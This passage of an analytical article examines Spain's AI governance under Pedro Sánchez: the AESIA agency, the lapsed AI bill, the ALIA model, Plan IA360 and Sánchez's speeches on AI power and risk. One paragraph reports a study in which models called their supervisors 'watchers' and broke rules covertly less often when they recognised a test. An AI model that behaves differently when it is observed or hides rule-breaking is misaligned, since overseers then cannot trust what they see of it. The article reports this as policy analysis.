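In December, ESMARTCITY (2023) listed the members of the agency's first governing council, which Artigas was to chair. The council appointed Ignacio Belda as director, and the official gazette published the appointment the following June (BOE, 2024). Staff worked from home until February 2025, when they moved into temporary offices in A Coruña (Casadomo, 2025). The government expected the agency to have 80 employees that year, according to La Voz de Ibiza. By September 2026, the agency had a new director, Alberto Gago, and had moved into its permanent seat, the La Terraza building.

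The ministry calls the agency Europe's first, which is true of separate agencies devoted to AI. The claim is weaker if it covers any public body with that task, because the Dutch data protection authority had opened a department to coordinate the oversight of algorithms in January 2023. Spain soon lost its lead in legislation. The EU's AI Act required every member state to name its authorities and set penalties by 2 August 2025. Denmark passed its law that spring and Italy in September, while Spain was still working on a draft.

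AESIA's independence is another weak point. The agency belongs to the digital ministry, which also promotes AI and pays for much of its use in government. Casadomo described a governing council of six ministry representatives, one AI expert and the director. The Act requires special guarantees of independence for bodies that supervise AI in policing, border control and the courts, and the government's bill gave most of that work to bodies other than AESIA.

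### The sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out compliance with a law under official supervision before they face penalties. Spain and the European Commission presented a pilot for the EU's AI Act in June 2022, and a royal decree set its rules in November 2023, a month before the EU reached agreement on the Act. Companies with high-risk AI systems worked through the draft requirements, which included managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping technical records and making sure a person could intervene. They then assessed their own systems and reported what had caused problems.

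Twelve companies took part in the AI sandbox, each with one system, in fields such as recruitment, biometrics, critical infrastructure and medical devices. Officials turned the lessons into 16 public guides. The guides are probably worth more than the direct help given to the twelve, since any company can use them. The ministry calls the sandbox the first in the EU. The data protection authority in Norway, which is not an EU member, had started one earlier.

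### The bill that lapsed

As an EU regulation, the AI Act applies directly in every member state, but Spain still needed a law to establish who enforces it and the penalties for breaking it. López took a first draft to the cabinet in March 2025. After a public consultation, the cabinet approved the bill on 26 May 2026, almost ten months after the EU deadline.

The *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), published by the Congreso de los Diputados, would have divided supervision among several bodies. AESIA would have overseen AI in employment, education, critical infrastructure and most essential services, and enforced the disclosure duties and the bans on manipulation, social scoring and reading emotions at work or school. The data protection agency would have overseen AI in border control and most biometrics, the judges' governing council AI in the courts and law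 enforcement, and the financial regulators AI in credit scoring and insurance. The bill did not cover general-purpose models, because the EU AI Act reserves their supervision to the European Commission, so AESIA could not have fined OpenAI over how it trains its models even if the bill had become law.

Fines would have reached €35 million or 7% of turnover for the most serious offences, such as using a banned system, and €500,000 or 0.5% for the least serious. Authorities could also have ordered a company to switch off a dangerous system. Public bodies would have faced only warnings and corrective orders. To compensate partly for this, the government added a chapter, not required by the Act, on the central administration. It provided for an inventory of the AI systems used in administrative procedures and an official in charge of AI who would advise on projects and purchases. Another clause,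 however, strengthened the secrecy of the systems that tax inspectors use against fraud.

López presented the bill as proof that regulation and innovation do not compete. It went to the economy committee in Congress on 8 June, with amendments due by the end of the month. The bill was an organic law, the kind the constitution requires for fundamental rights, and so needed an absolute majority in its final reading. Its prospects were doubtful from the start because Sánchez could not count on that majority.

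The AI bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved in October, as González Senosiain (2026) pointed out in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills that lapsed with the dissolution. A new government would have to reintroduce the AI bill and start the process again.

### What AESIA can do without it

By the government's own reasoning, AESIA cannot yet fine anyone for breaking the Act. The preamble to the government's bill states that only a law can define offences, grade the penalties and assign the power to impose them, and AESIA's statute is a royal decree, which ranks below a law. Yet the government told Congress that the agency would begin inspections in February 2025 and have full power to impose penalties from that August, La Voz de Ibiza reported. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder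 para multar* (2026) presented this as fact and put the maximum fine at €35 million. August 2025 is only the date on which the Act's chapter on penalties began to apply.

AESIA can advise, train, publish guides and prepare. In September 2026 it received officials from Poland and Lithuania seeking help applying the Act, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026). It also planned joint training with the local university. Other authorities can act under other laws. The data protection agency can fine a company whose AI misuses personal data, and since 5 October 2026 employers have had to explain in writing the algorithms used in decisions about each person's job.

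The gap matters less for now because much of what AESIA was meant to inspect is not yet subject to the rules it would enforce. *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (de la Serna, 2026) reports that the Act's disclosure duties took effect in August 2026, but that the EU postponed the safeguards on tools used in employment and migration. The bans and disclosure duties already apply, but Spanish law sets no fines for breaking them.

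### ALIA

ALIA is the part of the policy most closely tied to Sánchez personally. At a dinner before the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in February 2024, he promised a large language model trained in Spanish and in Spain's other official languages, such as Catalan, Basque and Galician. The argument for it was partly cultural, since commercial models are trained mostly on English text, and partly about dependence, since a government that builds services on those models relies on foreign companies for price, access and data handling.

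He presented the result on 20 January 2025 at HispanIA 2040, an event his government held in Madrid to set out how AI could improve life in Spain by 2040. He announced its first two uses, an assistant for the Tax Agency and a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure earlier. He also announced €150 million to help companies adopt AI.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center had trained the largest model, ALIA-40b, on its MareNostrum 5 machine for more than eight months. The model has 40 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 6.9 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, in 35 European languages. Training took an estimated 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a sixth of the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. ALIA was large for a public project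 but small compared with the leading companies' models.

The centre released a base model in January. It could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions, so developers had to adapt it before the public could chat with it. Early comparisons in the Spanish technology press placed it near Llama 2, which Meta had released in July 2023. A model eighteen months behind can still be useful to a town hall that wants to keep its data in-house and work in Galician, but it would struggle to attract users who are free to choose another.

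The ministry describes ALIA as the first public, open family of models of its kind in Europe, though it had partial precedents. BLOOM, an open model trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, already covered Spanish, Catalan and Basque, and was more than four times as large. The Barcelona centre itself had published smaller Spanish models, called MarIA, in 2021.

ALIA's cost is hard to establish. The *Atlas* gives the cost of most programmes but not of ALIA. The 2024 strategy set aside €90 million to expand MareNostrum 5, but that machine serves many other projects. The ministry lists town halls, the Alhambra, the Tax Agency and other public services as users, but does not say how many people they serve or whether ALIA works better than the alternatives. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, the case for ALIA rests on control over data and support for smaller languages.

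Spaniards use AI a great deal, though ALIA can explain little of that. When López presented the bill in May 2026, he called Spain a world leader in developing, adopting and regulating the technology. The outside rankings his ministry collected are good but more modest. Stanford University places Spain seventh in the world for the overall strength of its AI sector, and first only for mentions of AI in legislative proceedings between 2016 and 2024. Microsoft places it sixth for the use of generative AI, with 44.2% of working-age people using it. Eurostat found that 20.3% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, almost exactly the EU average.

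## What he argues about AI: power, risk and self-regulation

In his speeches on AI since September 2025, Sánchez has argued that a technology this powerful needs public rules and that a handful of companies are setting its course without them. He wants Spain to use a lot of AI and does not want to stop it. Over the year he became more hostile to the companies and began to warn that people could lose control of the technology.

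### From New York to New Delhi

Spain and Costa Rica led the United Nations negotiations that created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Sánchez spoke at the launch of the dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025. The official transcript, *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el evento Diálogo Global* (2025), lists the risks he saw: lost jobs, a wider gap between countries, disinformation, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and heavy energy use. He did not list loss of control over AI itself. He said the rise of AI was unstoppable but must not be ungovernable, and that neither private interests nor authoritarian regimes should keep the technology to themselves. He argued that no country could manage this alone, so he wanted the UN to take the lead, and he offered to host the panel's first meeting.

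He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as a precedent. Since then, he said, no country had used nuclear weapons against another. That is true, but none had done so in the previous twelve years either, and the number of nuclear-armed states has grown from three to nine. The agency also has inspectors who can count and seal physical material under agreements with governments, whereas the AI panel consists of 40 experts who write reports and have no right to enter a data centre.

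At the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 3 February 2026, Sánchez called social media a failed state and announced that Spain would bar under-16s from the platforms and require companies to check ages with more than a tick box. He also proposed making executives criminally liable for failing to remove illegal content, and creating a new offence of manipulating algorithms to amplify it. Elon Musk, who owns the social network X, called Sánchez a tyrant.

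An age limit works only if companies can tell who is under 16, which means checking adults too, with an identity document, a facial estimate or a digital credential. Critics object that this threatens privacy and anonymity, and teenagers can get around national checks by using a VPN to appear to be abroad. In Australia, where a similar ban began in December 2025, platforms closed 4.7 million accounts within weeks. This shows that companies can act on a large scale, but the figure does not measure how many children opened new accounts. EU law also restricts what Spain can demand of most large platforms, because their European base is in Ireland.

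Sánchez added loss of control to his argument at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February. In the speech, published as *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el plenario* (2026), he named "extreme concentration of power, misuse by malicious actors or loss of human control" as risks that were "real and growing", and said current safeguards fell short. He did not explain how people might lose control or propose a safeguard against it. His remedies were national rules and a global framework under the UN. His two Spanish examples, the Charter of Digital Rights and the supervisory agency AESIA, were designed mainly for other problems, such as discrimination and opaque decisions.

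### The Madrid speech and its figures

The UN panel held its first in-person meeting in the Congress of Deputies in Madrid on 22 April 2026. Sánchez opened it with his fullest statement of the argument, which the government published as *Intervención del presidente del Gobierno en la inauguración de la primera reunión* (2026). He said five companies held almost 60% of the world market for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. All five came from the country that held 74% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the EU had 5%. Private investors in the United States had put $286 billion into AI in 2025, and he was convinced that only a tiny part of it had gone to safety. He concluded that this was no longer a market but an oligarchy in the making, and that elected governments had to help decide the technology's direction.

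The investment figure matches Stanford University's AI Index, as does Sánchez's statement that American private investment was 23 times China's. The index counts money that private companies raise from investors, so it leaves out what Microsoft or Google spend on their own data centres, and much of China's state funding. Sánchez said the sum equalled 17% of Spain's annual output, though at 2025 exchange rates it was nearer 15%.

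The 74% figure is plausible but less well supported. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three quarters of the capacity in its database of AI supercomputers. The database covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total and recorded where the machines were, not who controlled them. The 60% figure is the hardest to check because Sánchez did not name the five companies or define the market, and the share varies greatly depending on whether one counts chips, cloud services or chatbot subscriptions.

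He gave no figure for spending on safety. Companies do not publish a comparable total, and one would be hard to define because some of the training that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. A research group at Georgetown University classed about 2% of the AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 as safety research. This is consistent with Sánchez's claim, but it counts papers rather than spending.

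Even if all his figures are right, they show that a few companies have a great deal of power, but not that they use it carelessly. Concentration could even make supervision easier, since an authority would have fewer developers to watch. Spreading computing power to more countries would weaken the oligarchy he fears, but it would also let more developers build the other thing he fears, a system that nobody can control.

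Sánchez drew the rest of his case from history. The steam engine brought both industrial growth and child labour, and unions, scientists, companies and lawmakers had to work together to turn it into general prosperity. Governments and scientists had limited the use of nuclear energy, though he now thought the nuclear powers needed to negotiate a new treaty. Social media was supposed to make society more democratic but had become a failed state, a phrase he had used in Dubai.

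He ended with a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI systems for deception. He said the models called their human supervisors "watchers" and acted differently when they knew they were being observed. The study broadly supports him. The word appears in the models' reasoning, and they broke rules covertly less often when they recognised a test, although the researchers had designed the situations to provoke such rule-breaking.

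Sánchez wanted an AI "governed by common rules for all", in the English wording of La Moncloa's *UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The United States, which he had just described as dominant, opposed even the panel. It was one of two states that voted against the appointment of the panel's members in the General Assembly in February, while 117 voted in favour. Sánchez also accepted that regulation alone would struggle to steer AI without the agreement of companies and the help of scientists, and he pointed to a forum that Spain had set up with the UN in which governments and companies define standards together.

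### "Self-regulation does not work"

He was much less conciliatory on 21 September 2026, when he presented Plan IA360 to employers and union officials at the Moncloa Palace, his official seat. Stanciuc (2026) quotes his central line, "self-regulation does not work", in *Spain’s prime minister thinks the AI industry’s safety warnings*. Sánchez said he had read an interview in which one of the "techno-oligarchs" asked for trust, and that his own answer was no. He said AI development had gone from a race to a stampede. Navarro (2026), in *Sánchez pide un contrato social para la IA y advierte*, reports that he called a stampede in very few hands the perfect cocktail for misuse.

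He opened with William Vanderbilt, the American railway owner who told a reporter in the 1880s that he cared about his stockholders and not about the public. A company's managers answer to its owners, so even honest managers will tend to neglect harms to other people unless a law makes those harms costly. On this view, it matters little whether the head of an AI company is trustworthy.

Sánchez also questioned whether the companies' warnings were sincere. Without naming anyone, he said that recent statements by key figures made it hard to know what was true, and that part of their aim might be to attract investors. Nine days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported it the same day. The companies were warning that AI could soon improve on its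 own and escape human control, according to Reuters' *Spanish PM Sanchez says AI industry cannot be self-regulated* (2026).

This was the same danger that Sánchez had called real and growing in February. The two positions are compatible, because a company can profit from a true warning that makes its product sound powerful. But in September he treated developers' testimony as a reason for doubt, whereas in April he had used similar testimony to support his case. He told the UN panel then that even the creators of the most powerful models did not believe the market could govern AI alone, and he closed with a study that OpenAI had co-written.

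He could cite sources on the risk other than the companies. The International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats loss of control as a serious possibility, though it notes that experts disagree about how likely it is.

The companies' commercial motive is also less simple than he suggested. El Salto's *El cártel del miedo y cómo Pedro Sánchez compró el pánico* (2026), a criticism from the left, reported that the call for a slowdown sent chipmakers' shares down and those of cybersecurity companies up. Chipmakers supply the companies that made the call, so a wish to attract investors does not easily explain it. The companies had also asked for an exemption from competition law, which is a stronger ground for suspicion than fundraising. The exemption would let them agree on a common pace, which might reduce the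 danger but would also protect their lead over smaller rivals.

Sánchez's case for public supervision holds whether or not the companies mean what they say. If they do, they are admitting that they cannot slow down by themselves, and if they don't, governments need another source of information. He also attacked the self-regulation that Donald Trump defends, saying in Galicia on 1 October that it was a mistake to put the fox in charge of the hens (El Español, *Sánchez, en Galicia, sobre la autorregulación de la IA que defiende Trump*, 2026).

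### Plan IA360

La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360* (2026) describes the plan as a set of concrete actions for the following twelve months. The plan combined money for companies, new infrastructure, supervision and talks about work.

The largest new item for companies was a voucher scheme worth about €600 million to help small firms and self-employed people adopt AI. TIC's en la Web's *IA360 promete un contrato social con la IA* (2026), a post on a technology blog, reported that payments would depend on reaching set stages in adopting the tools. Spain has roughly three million small and medium-sized businesses, counting the self-employed, so the money would come to about €200 each if all of them applied. The scheme could therefore pay for useful projects in only a minority of them.

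Sánchez wanted more than half of Spanish companies to use AI by 2030. Among companies with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose by nine percentage points in 2025, according to Eurostat. Reaching 50% by 2030 would take about six points a year, so the target is not especially ambitious for companies of that size. It is harder to reach if it includes the very small businesses that Eurostat leaves out, which the voucher is partly meant for. The target also doesn't measure how much companies gain from AI, so one that occasionally drafts a letter with a chatbot could count the same as one that has used AI to reorganise its production.

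The gigafactory is a very large data centre for training and running advanced models. The cabinet had authorised €719 million for it on 16 June, three months before the plan (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026). The money was for a stake in a public-private consortium that would compete for EU support. The ministry aimed to give Spain and Europe their own computing power and reduce their dependence on foreign technology. The plan also included new models for climate, health and energy, developed with the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

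Data centres use a lot of electricity and often water, and Sánchez said communities would judge them by how much they used. He promised high environmental standards and benefits for the places that host them. He said people should see AI as an opportunity, not as a tool for depleting their scarce resources.

He promised stricter oversight of advanced AI models and stronger cyber defences against what he called "aggressive" frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Spain can strengthen its defences, but the European Commission supervises the developers, so the Spanish government can mostly press the Commission to act, contribute expertise and control what Spanish public bodies buy.

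The "social contract" was the least defined part. Sánchez invited unions and employers to begin talks in October, mainly about job security, and called for a broad national agreement. Unions could use such talks to bargain over retraining, or how companies introduce AI, before jobs disappear. But an agreement between employers and unions cannot bind an AI developer in California, and any new legal right for workers would still need a majority in Congress.

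### The criticisms

Sánchez himself raised the complaint that regulation slows innovation, and replied that business leaders had been making it for 150 years. In April he had also argued that the European rules were meant to channel innovation and could not stop it even if that were their aim. The history of Vanderbilt's own industry, railways, partly supports him. The United States created a federal railway regulator in 1887, and the network kept growing until 1916. But controls on prices and routes helped push railway companies into bankruptcy over the following decades, and Congress loosened the rules in 1980. The age of the objection does not make it wrong, and the EU itself has postponed some of the AI Act's requirements.

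The right accused Sánchez of opportunism. Barquin (2026), in *Sánchez se refugia ahora en la IA*, published by the conservative outlet Libertad Digital, described him as now taking refuge in AI. His earlier speeches are the best answer to this, since he had argued for public control of AI for a year, in New York, New Delhi and Madrid, before an election was in sight. But they do not explain why he announced a twelve-month programme a few weeks before parliament was dissolved, without a new budget or a dependable majority. His conviction was probably real, and the subject also suited him because he had more room to act abroad than at home.

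The third criticism is that the plan contradicts itself. TIC's en la Web asked how Spain could compete for world leadership in adopting AI while slowing the frontier models. Sánchez had partly answered this in April, when he said that Spain's vocation was to contribute to responsible AI and not to take part in the race. A government can consistently encourage a workshop to use AI for its accounts and still want limits on the training of much more powerful systems.

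The harder problem is that a subsidy for adoption would pass some public money on to the American firms whose power Sánchez wants to reduce, because many of the tools that small companies buy run on those firms' models. He could reply that the gigafactory and the Barcelona models are meant to provide an alternative, but companies can use the voucher long before a European supplier is ready to compete.

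El Salto doubted that the alternative was public. It accused Sánchez of adopting the industry's own category of "frontier model" and of handing ownership of computing power to Telefónica and ACS, two large Spanish companies. The first point is weak, because any regulator needs a way to identify the most capable models. The second is stronger, because in New Delhi Sánchez himself had described the gigafactory as a Telefónica-led initiative. His answer was technological sovereignty, meaning control from Spain and Europe, and the state does have a stake in the consortium and owns 10% of Telefónica. Spanish and European control would reduce dependence on the United States, but it would not by itself put AI "in the general interest, not in the hands of a few", as he had promised in the same speech.

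### What the next government inherits

Sánchez lost the election less than ten weeks after he presented the plan, with most of its twelve months still to run. The clearest financial commitment, €719 million for the gigafactory, predates the plan, and as caretaker prime minister he cannot propose laws to carry out the rest of it.

A government led by the PP would not have to continue the programme. The gigafactory probably has the best prospects, because large companies have joined the project and it could bring European money to Spain. The social contract depends far more on a government that wants to negotiate it. The PP reacted favourably to the ban for under-16s in February and said it had proposed something similar, while Vox, whose votes Feijóo needs, opposed it.
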